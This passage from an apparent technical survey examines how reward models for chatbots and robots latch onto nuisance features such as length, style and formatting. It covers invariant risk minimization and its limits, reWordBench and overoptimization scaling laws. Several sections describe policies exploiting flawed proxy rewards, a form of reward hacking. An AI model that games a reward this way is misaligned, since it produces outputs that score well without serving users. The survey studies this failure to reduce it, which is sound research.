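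GIFT gives a language model descriptions of what the person did and of what a standard controller would have done in the same scene, and asks for the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model decides for each one whether it matters under that intent. If it does, GIFT replaces it with the training object that played the same role, and otherwise with a generic distractor. Writing f for this replacement and ω for the inferred intent, the reward of a new trajectory ξ′ is

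R̃(ξ′ | ω) = R( f(ξ′) ).

The old reward R therefore scores only familiar objects, though in new positions. Clay is equivalent to a paintbrush if the goal is to pack art supplies, but not if the goal is to set aside painting supplies.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward ranked the trajectory the person would prefer above another. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and by 7% on the two easier ones. It also beat the same language model without the inferred intent, so the demonstrations contributed something beyond the model's common sense. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable item.

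They also bound the error that the replacement can introduce, by assuming that the reward changes little between states that the language model rates as similar. In GIFT the language model answers only yes or no, so a yes counts as perfect similarity and the bound becomes zero, which is reassuring only if the yes is correct. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intent may be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT cannot abstain when it is uncertain. The demonstration fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack paintbrushes", just as the toy-box comparisons fit both size and colour. The choice between them depends on the language model's expectations about what people usually want, so GIFT would serve a user with an unusual purpose poorly.

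### What reward models memorize

The strongest evidence against relying on ordinary training comes from chatbot reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on two sets of human preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The PRISM data set, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users and 21 chatbots. The other data set, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs.

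They trained the reward model on 25 random subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and left out 5 times. For each pair they then computed

memorization = (average probability of the human's choice when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was not).

A high value means that the model gets the pair right only after training on it. To identify these pairs, the researchers measured 84 features of every answer, added the data sets' own records about users and chatbots, and trained a small network to predict the results from all of this.

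In PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model did on unseen pairs. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, so it must have picked up their style. It gave high scores to answers from chatbots that people tended to prefer. When a person chose a less popular chatbot's answer, the reward model often got the pair wrong unless it had trained on it. In terms of Moya and colleagues' formula, style correlates with quality here and receives some of quality's weight.

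In COMMUNITY, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or their topics. However, nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the data set's creators added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model memorized a trait of that wave. The group's preferences might also differ in ways that the measured features missed. Either way, broadening the data gave the reward model something new to memorize.

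On unseen pairs, the reward model relied on length and compliance with the request, and it had to memorize exceptions such as refusals that people preferred or good one-word answers. Much of its memorization was also on pairs where the person had a strong preference, which should be the easiest to get right with a general rule.

These are statistical associations and don't show how the reward model computes its scores. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair. Defenders of pretraining can object that a model with about a billion parameters is tiny. Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated a reduced version with a larger model from the same family, although that model is still much smaller than the largest in use. They recommend tests that hold out whole groups of users or whole chatbots, because an ordinary test set contains the same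 artefacts as the training data, so a model can score well by learning them.

### Invariances that nobody has checked

A pretrained model can have invariances that no designer would have listed, as GIFT's handling of modelling clay shows. But the developer doesn't know which invariances it has. For example, you could not tell from GPT-5's average error that it would do almost five times worse on one robot than on another.

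*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that score how far a robot has got with its task, describes the scores of an untuned pretrained model as a rough semantic prior. Developers often have to rescale the scores or set thresholds before using them as rewards. Fine-tuning can introduce its own shortcuts. Many methods label later frames of a successful video as closer to completion. This needs no manual labeling and scales to any number of robots, but it teaches the model to reward elapsed time as much as progress.

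In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on such labels from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects and simulations. The average error in estimated progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 to 0.302. Exact accuracy across eleven possible levels rose only from 13.10% to 13.87%, compared with about 9% for guessing. Policies trained on the resulting rewards improved. But elapsed time matches the label in all 24 sources, so adding another source labelled the same way would not weaken the shortcut, and IRM would not remove it either.

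The remedy is to include recordings in which time passes without progress, such as a robot that drops the object and starts again. Artificial failures can help, but Zhang and colleagues warn that implausible ones add artefacts that a policy can exploit. For example, a video cut off halfway may end with the arm in mid-air, and a reward model could learn to penalize the arm's position instead of the unfinished task.

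A developer can test what a reward model has learned by moving the camera, pairing a video with the wrong instruction, or showing a robot that stalls and undoes its work. These tests are needed even when the reward improves a policy, because a reward can do that without tracking progress accurately. Each test requires someone to decide what should and should not change the score, so a developer who chose a pretrained model to avoid listing nuisance features still has to list them to check the model.

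## What must be known in advance

Researchers disagree about whether a training program can learn from the data which changes should not affect the score, or whether someone has to specify them. Invariant risk minimization comes closest to learning them from the data, because it needs only a record of each example's source. Several groups have worked out mathematically when such a record is enough and what is possible without one.

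### One data set, two explanations

Companies often merge preference data from many sources and lose track of where each pair came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data alone are not enough to identify which features are nuisances. Their example uses the same percentages as the worked example with shape and colour. The next table shows how often each feature matches the label in two possible worlds.

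| | If shape determines the label | If colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| Shape, second environment | 75% | 70% |
| Colour, first environment | 90% | 85% |
| Colour, second environment | 80% | 85% |

Once the environments are pooled, the two worlds have the same distribution of shape, colour and label. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. A method given only the pooled data must therefore return the same model in both worlds, however much data it receives, and that model will rely on a nuisance in at least one of them. If the environments are marked, IRM can tell the worlds apart, because only the true cause matches the label at the same rate in every environment.

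Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a nuisance feature is related to the label in pooled data, some other division into causes and nuisances fits the data exactly as well. In the example, the pooled counts are consistent with colour producing the label and with the label producing colour, so we cannot tell from them which it was.

Some methods are nevertheless meant to find the environments automatically. One of them, EIIL, trains an ordinary model, uses its errors to split the data into groups, and then looks for features that are stable across the groups. Another, LfF, gives more weight to examples that a simple first model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues tested both methods on the coloured digits and on a version in which colour determined the label and shape was the nuisance. The table shows accuracy after the nuisance's correlation with the label reversed.

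| Method | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM with marked environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM on the original digits and failed badly on the other version. It works if the ordinary model has learned the nuisance, an assumption about the task that nobody can check in the pooled data. CausalRM, the reward model that splits its representation without a list of attributes, also has no term that compares environments, so its good results must depend on some assumption in its design that happened to suit the mathematics and dialogue data.

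### Side information that can replace the record

Lin and colleagues propose using side information Z, such as the date or place at which someone collected an example. A small network sorts the examples into groups using Z alone, and it learns to choose the grouping that makes the current model's features look as unstable as possible. The model trains against it to minimize

R + λ · Σ over groups k of [ R_k(shared classifier) − R_k(classifier refitted to group k) ],

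where R is the ordinary loss and R_k the loss in group k. The bracket is positive when a group would prefer a different classifier.

The method finds the right features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. The side information must add nothing about the label once the causal features are known:

H(Y | causal features, grouping) = H(Y | causal features),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y. Also, for every nuisance feature, some grouping must change its relation to the label. The proof compares costs. The causal features incur no penalty under any grouping, while adding a nuisance feature incurs at least a fixed amount, so a large enough λ outweighs whatever accuracy the nuisance contributes. Dropping a causal feature raises the ordinary loss by more than it could save. The conditions are also necessary within this setting. If a nuisance is stable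 under every possible grouping, including it costs nothing and improves the predictions, so the best solution includes it.

The first condition rules out grouping by the label. Suppose a program put all items whose shape matches the label into one group and the rest into another. Shape, the true cause, would then always be right in one group and never in the other, so it would look unstable.

In a test with time as the side information, the method's worst accuracy across four test environments was 85.4%, against 85.5% for IRM with the true environments and 57.3% for pooled training. The method did worse when the side information was less informative. Lin and colleagues also tested it on detecting smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut and annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses" as the side information. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with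 four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM given the gender labels.

Choosing Z for preference data also requires prior knowledge. Rater identity is an obvious candidate, but it breaks the first condition if raters apply different standards to equally good answers. If one group checks facts and another doesn't, accuracy predicts the label better in the first group, and the method would treat accuracy as a nuisance.

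### A nuisance that never varies

A complete record of sources does not help if the sources are too alike. If colour in the worked example matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, a red item would have the same probability of label 1 in each, and colour would pass IRM's test as well as shape does. A rule that uses both features would have zero penalty at any value of λ and a loss of 0.28, against 0.56 for shape alone, so IRM would choose it. The rule follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so it would be right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment.

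IRM can also discard the feature we want the model to use. Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 75% of the time in one and 65% in the other, perhaps because the second group of raters was less careful about shape. IRM would then keep colour and discard shape.

Statisticians who study invariant features state these requirements as explicit assumptions. For example, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) assumes that leaving out a true predictor breaks the invariance, that adding a spurious one introduces differences between environments, and that a spurious predictor cannot exactly make up for a missing true one. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), two such assumptions are each necessary. Without one, an incomplete set of causes can look invariant, and without the other, a set that includes effects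 of the label can look invariant. An extra environment sometimes resolves the ambiguity. In simulations in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features looked invariant across two environments, but only one still did after a third environment was added.

Adding environments helps only if they differ in the right respects. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure diversity by γ, the amount by which the average nuisance feature shifts between environments when the causal features are held fixed. If γ is zero, as in the example with colour at 90%, the causal part can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one regime they analyse, the data requirement is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. They suggest that developers estimate diversity before blaming the algorithm, by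 checking how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. Even a large γ doesn't guarantee success, because the environments may differ greatly in length but not at all in flattery.

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which the environments do contain enough information, but no fast algorithm can extract it if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. An exhaustive search over candidate features succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but any efficient method that succeeded would also solve that search problem. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary reward data are this difficult.

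### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each item has a label y of 1 or −1. Its causal features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c in every environment. Its nuisance features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The learner receives a mixture of both and has unlimited data.

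Let E be the number of environments and dₑ the number of nuisance dimensions. If the mixing is linear and the model extracts its features linearly, then, apart from degenerate cases, IRM's best solution is the correct one exactly when

E > dₑ.

With too few environments, some combination of nuisance features looks invariant. Suppose two nuisance features, length and flattery, each have a standard deviation of 1, and there are two groups of raters. In one group, good answers average +1.0 on length and +0.2 on flattery, with the signs reversed for bad answers. In the other group, the length and flattery averages are swapped. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages +1.2 for good answers in both groups and has the same spread, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both. IRM therefore accepts "length plus flattery" as a stable sign of quality. A third group in which good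 answers average +1.0 on both features would break this invariance, because the sum would average +2.0.

The general proof works the same way. To look invariant, a combination of the nuisance features has to satisfy one equation per environment, and it has dₑ weights to adjust. A solution exists if there are no more equations than weights and the environments' averages are linearly independent. The solution uses real information about the label, so it has a lower training loss than the correct predictor, and IRM selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when a nuisance combination is predictive enough, a predictor that uses only nuisance features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the correct one.

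This requirement is hard to meet for text. Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of every chatbot answer. If only half of them were nuisances that varied independently, linear IRM would need at least 43 sources.

The result for non-linear models is more discouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the causal features in balls around each training environment's average nuisance features, and all the features everywhere else, as ERM would. The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of nuisance dimensions, dₑ, grows. With 100 nuisance dimensions and balls whose radius is about 1.4 times the typical distance from the centre, their bound on this share is about 4 in a million. IRM's penalty is therefore almost zero, and the model looks correct on nearly every training example. In a new environment far enough from all the training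 ones, nearly every item falls outside the balls. If the correlation with the nuisance features also reverses strongly enough, the model is wrong on more than about 97% of items.

The proof shows that such a model exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. IRM did work on the coloured digits with a neural network, but the digits had only two colours, both common in training, so the reversed test set contained no unfamiliar colours. A reward model is less protected because a policy moves into regions that the training data never covered. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM could be expected to do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the possibilities, which supports the engineers who prefer broader data.

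### What the practical penalty misses

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate problem in IRMv1, the approximation people use in practice. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the scores by a constant would lower the loss in an environment, and a model can pass that check while relying on a nuisance.

Their example again has two features. Shape is wrong 10% of the time everywhere. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Labels are 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Let a be the model's score when shape and colour both indicate label 1, and b its score when shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1. Reversing both features reverses the sign of the score. Write α for shape's error rate and β for colour's. The penalty is zero in an environment when

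(1 − α − β + 2αβ)·a² + (α + β − 2αβ)·b² = (1 − α − β)·a + (β − α)·b.

Both sides change linearly with β, so a model that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at every value. Extra environments of this kind therefore cannot rule it out. Collecting the terms that contain β gives

(a − b) · [ (1 − 2α)(a + b) − 1 ] = 0.

One way to satisfy this is a = b, where the model ignores colour. The other is a + b = 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 here and, combined with the rest of the equation, allows a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. This second model uses colour but still has zero penalty, and the practical method selects it because its training loss is lower. The next table gives the losses with unlimited data and a fully enforced penalty.

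| Environment | Pooled training | Exact IRM | Practical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

All three models classify every item by its shape, so their accuracy is the same. They differ in the size of their scores, which is what a policy responds to. Recolouring an object changes the score by 0.49 under pooled training, by 0.66 under the practical penalty, and not at all under exact IRM. Raising λ increases the dependence on colour, so a developer who saw a remaining colour bias and strengthened the penalty would make the bias worse.

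The failure was milder in real training. On digits coloured to match the failure case, neural networks trained with the practical penalty did about as well as those trained with ERM. The penalty's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Enforcing exact invariance on a finite sample can also rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which the scalar version of IRM learns the right predictor and shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. The only predictor that still satisfied the constraint in all three scored every item zero. The penalty therefore has to be loose enough to tolerate sampling noise, and there is no principled way to choose how loose.

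They also asked when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. If the environments merely vary continuously with some underlying parameter, it may not extend, even with infinitely many training environments, because the relationship can change direction outside the observed range. If the variation is analytic, meaning that its behaviour in any small range determines its behaviour everywhere, two environments are almost always enough for exact IRM. That result covers inputs and labels with finitely many values. The training environments cannot confirm that real raters or kitchens vary this regularly, so this remains an assumption.

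### The same limits for reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for preference data. It assumes that hidden factors generate each text, some relevant to quality and others spurious.

In one version, the developer supplies a measurable stand-in for the spurious factors, such as length. The relevant factors can then be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if the distribution of the spurious factors changes enough with the stand-in. If a learned representation is independent of length, every event defined on it has the same probability at all lengths. If the representation still contained some of the spurious factors, the probability of some event would change with length, which is a contradiction. Two values of the stand-in are enough for recovery. However, the theorem defines the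 relevant factors as those independent of length, so any part of quality that correlates with length counts as spurious, and the method discards it for the same reason that a decorrelation penalty does.

In the other version, the developer has no stand-in but has several raters, each of whom responds to some of the factors. If the first rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and the second to factors 3 to 5, the theorem treats the shared factors, 3 and 4, as quality. It requires that the raters' judgements vary enough, that the reward functions are linear in the factors, that every rater responds to all the relevant factors, and that no spurious factor is one every rater responds to. Ng and colleagues note that such a spurious factor would look exactly like a real one.

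Both requirements are doubtful for chatbots. Raters may all prefer long or confident answers, and if some raters can't spot a bug in a program, they no longer all favor correctness, so the method would discard it. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a stand-in.

### Methods that claim to need little knowledge

TRAIL and Crome do not require a list of nuisance features, but each relies on other knowledge. Żołna and colleagues argue that regularization and augmentation cannot remove spurious associations in general, because additional assumptions are needed when the data do not determine the model. TRAIL's constraining sets supply these assumptions. Using the first ten frames of each episode as a constraining set assumes that nothing relevant to the task happens in them. A person can check this by watching the frames, which is easier than listing every visual difference between two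 recordings. Żołna and colleagues do not try to automate the choice of constraining sets.

Crome relies on a language model, which Srivastava and colleagues call an oracle, to name the qualities that matter (the causal attributes). They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that this relationship would stay the same with different raters or a different answer generator. Crome therefore requires a list of what should matter instead of what should not. This is less work if, as they also assume, an answer has far fewer causal attributes than spurious ones.

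The oracle's list of quality attributes can still be wrong. If it omits an attribute, such as whether medical advice is safe, none of the rewrites trains the reward model to score that attribute. If it includes a formal tone, the rewrites train the reward model to give formal responses higher scores.

Advocates of causal methods accept that some prior knowledge is necessary. In the position paper *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that no algorithm can generalize to every new environment without prior knowledge in the form of causal assumptions. He also claims that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The example with colour at 90% shows how much depends on that condition, and judging whether a set of environments is diverse enough requires knowing the likely nuisances.

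### What a wrong assumption costs

When a designer removes a feature that matters, the reward model can no longer distinguish good behaviour from bad. Suppose a robot must lift the red block and leave the blue one alone, and the training videos are augmented with colour jitter, which shifts all the hues in an image by a random amount. If the shifts are large, the model cannot identify the red block, so it gives both kinds of lift the same score. The mistake is obvious if half the lifts in training raised the red block, because accuracy falls to 50%. It is easy to miss if 95% of them did, because a model that scores every lift as correct is still 95% accurate. A policy trained on that model can then lift whichever block is closer, since both earn the same reward.

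In text, whether a feature matters can depend on the prompt. Length is a nuisance when a user asks for the capital of France, but a short answer is a poor one when the user asks for a detailed explanation. The invariance should hold only for some prompts x:

r(x, c, n) = r(x, c, n′) only where n is a nuisance for x.

The penalties on named attributes compare answers across all prompts, so they would also push the model to ignore requests for detail. To limit a penalty to prompts where the attribute should not matter, a person or another model has to sort the prompts.

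Image classifiers can have the same defect without anyone intending it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that deep networks are too invariant to relevant changes as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. On handwritten digits and photographs, they could alter the content that defines the class in almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard classification loss, which trains a network to find some features that predict the label but does little to make it use the rest.

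Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes classifiers trained to keep their answer when an image changes by less than a fixed amount. Some changes within that limit alter what the image shows, and attacks that used such changes fooled the robust classifiers more often than they fooled ordinary classifiers. The training wrongly treated these changes as irrelevant, much like the colour jitter in the example with the red block.

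A developer can test for excessive invariance with pairs of responses that should receive different scores. Yang and colleagues did this by changing only the final answer of a mathematical solution. Tests that vary only nuisance features cannot reveal the problem, because a reward model that gives everything the same score passes all of them.

The next table compares what each approach needs and how it fails when an assumption is wrong.

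| Approach | What someone must supply | What training works out | How a wrong assumption shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Alterations that leave the reward unchanged | How to score altered inputs | The model ignores something relevant, such as the colour of a block |
| Domain randomization | Simulator parameters, their ranges and a true reward | Behaviour that works across the ranges | Failure in conditions outside the ranges, or no learning if they are too wide |
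| Penalties on named attributes | A measure of each nuisance and the reason it correlates with the label | How to predict preferences from what remains | Good long answers lose points, and unlisted biases remain |
| Matched images and constraining sets | Examples that differ only in irrelevant ways | Which features differ | The model loses task information that the examples contain, and keeps nuisances they lack |
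| Crome's rewrites | A language model that can name and edit the relevant qualities | Which surface features to ignore | The model neglects omitted qualities and learns the side effects of rewriting |
| IRM | The source of each example, from sources that vary the nuisances but not the causes | Which features are unstable | The model keeps stable nuisances and drops causes that vary |
| Grouping by side information | Information unrelated to the label once the causes are known | The groups and the unstable features | As for IRM |
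| Broad data and pretraining | Data that contain counterexamples to each shortcut | Everything else | Errors in particular places that the average accuracy hides |

The methods that require the least advance knowledge also have the fewest explicit assumptions to inspect. An engineer who writes down "recolour every object" is claiming that colour doesn't matter, and a colleague can dispute that before training starts. IRM assumes that every nuisance varies across the sources and no cause does, which is harder to dispute because nobody has listed the nuisances or the causes.

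## How much robustness is left after optimization

Even when a designer's assumptions are right, they still have to check whether the reward model learned the intended invariance. Most studies of invariance training report a gain on a fixed test set as evidence, but sceptics doubt that the gain lasts once a policy is optimized to score highly on the reward model.

Researchers test the robustness of reward models in three increasingly demanding ways. The first is to measure accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Tien and colleagues' robot rewards had high accuracy on this test, but the policies trained on them mostly failed. The second is to rewrite the pairs without changing their meaning and check whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. The third is to optimize a policy or a selection procedure for a high score, then measure the true quality of the resulting behaviour.

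### Rewrites that keep the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Crome's designers had to rebuild, applies 28 kinds of rewriting to the test pairs of RewardBench. Some rewrites follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or a text converted to speech and back. A few apply to only one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. The test checks the ranking of the two answers and not their scores, because added quotation marks may make an answer slightly worse, but they make both answers worse by the same amount, so the order should not change.

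Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on rewritten inputs, and all of them lost accuracy. On some rewrites they did worse than guessing. One cause was reliance on formatting. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution gave its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output a score for each answer, the one that was originally most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

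They then tried to train a sturdier model on answers that people had scored. For each answer y with human score s, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimized

( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²,

with α set to 10. The second term is the consistency penalty for altered images, with a paraphrase in place of a change in brightness. For comparison, they trained another model by augmentation, which treats each paraphrase as one more example with score s. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the rewritten ones.

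| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 93.0%, 80.8% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 67.5%, 54.6% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 79.8%, 72.6% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 85.2%, 67.0% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy drop on chat, from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but 3.1 points of that improvement come from a lower starting accuracy. On safety, the penalized model was less accurate than the ordinary one both before and after rewriting, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. In the other three categories, it was three to four points more accurate than the ordinary model on rewritten pairs, and it beat augmentation in all four. Paraphrases were the only rewrites used in training, but the drop on chat also fell across the other kinds of rewriting, from 15.9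 to 8.3 points.

These drops probably understate the problem for a policy. Wu and colleagues chose their rewrites without reference to any particular reward model, and they expect rewrites fitted to one model to do more damage. Policy training fits outputs to one reward model in the same way. They also found that some rewrites changed the scores drastically without changing the ranking, and a policy trains on the scores.

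They came closer to the hardest measure by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, then fine-tuning a language model on the chosen answers. The penalized model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both judged the comparisons and wrote the paraphrases, so a bias towards its own phrasing might explain part of the lead. The experiment also tested only one number of candidates, so it can't show whether the lead would last under more optimization pressure.

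### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers need the true reward at every stage of optimization to observe overoptimization, and human judgements cost too much for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

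They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to prefer answers that the starting policy would rarely give. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 samples and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

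best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d).

Both curves rise and then fall. The constant α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast exploitation of the proxy cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward available at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence isn't a common measure of optimization pressure for the two methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models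 (2026)* also describes similar degradation in DPO.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss resist optimization equally well. This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' finding that more accurate rewards could produce worse policies, but Gao's proxies differed only in size and amount of data. Invariance training changes which errors a reward model makes, and two models with equally many errors can differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them.

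### The best of 100 answers

A small calculation shows what a partial invariance is worth. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

r = q + w·s,

where q is the answer's true quality, s is a nuisance such as length, and w is the weight that the nuisance has kept. Suppose also that q and s are independent across the policy's answers, and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy produces 100 independent answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

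The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + w²), and its excess divides between q and w·s in proportion to their variances, a result that Gao and colleagues state for a true reward with independent normal noise. The chosen answer therefore has, on average,

q = 2.51 / √(1 + w²) and s = 2.51·w / √(1 + w²).

| Weight on the nuisance | Accuracy on random pairs | Rise in quality | Rise in the nuisance |
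|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 0 |

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.3 recovers about 86% of the lost quality. But the chosen answers are still 0.72 standard deviations longer than average, even though the reward model now ranks 91% of pairs correctly.

The benefit is smaller if the reward model has many shortcuts. With ten independent nuisances, each with a weight of 0.3, quality rises by 1.82. Making the reward exactly invariant to one of them increases that gain only to 1.86. This illustrates the objection that a list of named attributes will be too short.

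In this model, quality always rises with more samples, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall and concluded that their proxies' errors can't all be noise of this simple kind. One way to produce a fall is to make large deviations in the nuisance harmful. Let the true value of an answer be q − 0.3·s², so that slightly unusual lengths lower it a little and extreme lengths lower it a lot. The next table gives the true value of the chosen answer relative to the average answer.

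| Answers sampled | Weight 1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 2.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 3.34 |

With a weight of 1, the true value peaks at around 100 samples and then declines, while the learned score climbs from 2.18 to 5.45. With a weight of 0.3, the peak lies far beyond any number of samples anyone could draw, so the reward is safe to use for selection even though it is still not invariant.

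The example makes the reward model look more robust than it would be in practice. Length and quality are often correlated in real answers. Real errors may also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would give a few answers far too high a score. Most importantly, selection only chooses among the starting policy's answers, whereas reinforcement learning can push s far outside the range of any sample, where w may change. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher, the weight on velocity was also small, but its effect became large when the arm began to spin.

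### How far the preference data reach

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

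σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Both limits come from how far the best answer can exceed the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of n normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log n). A policy that can move only a distance K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Raising K much beyond log(pM) therefore adds no further gain and risks overoptimization.

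They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any number of candidates. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the √(log M) curve.

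Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly under either curve. If the peak is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%, and raising it another 10% would take about 14 times as many comparisons. A 10% increase is therefore a useful target for invariance methods, because it would match the gain from several million extra labels.

However, the formula describes favourable data. The labels came from the gold model, sometimes with random noise, so they had no systematic bias relative to the true reward. If annotators reward length, the peak will be lower than the formula predicts. The proof also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so it leaves out generalization, which is how a reward model learns both useful rules and shortcuts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

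### BiasReducer and its baselines

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to a common test of the methods themselves. It compares its own method with two others on five public reward models and three bias benchmarks.

Like HARVE, BiasReducer edits only the weights w on the network's internal vector h. It works from seven predefined attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A small auxiliary network learns to read each attribute from h, with help from measurements such as word counts and from controlled rewrites. For each attribute, C is the covariance between h and that reading, and the edit is

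w′ = w − λ · ( (w · C) / (C · C) ) · C.

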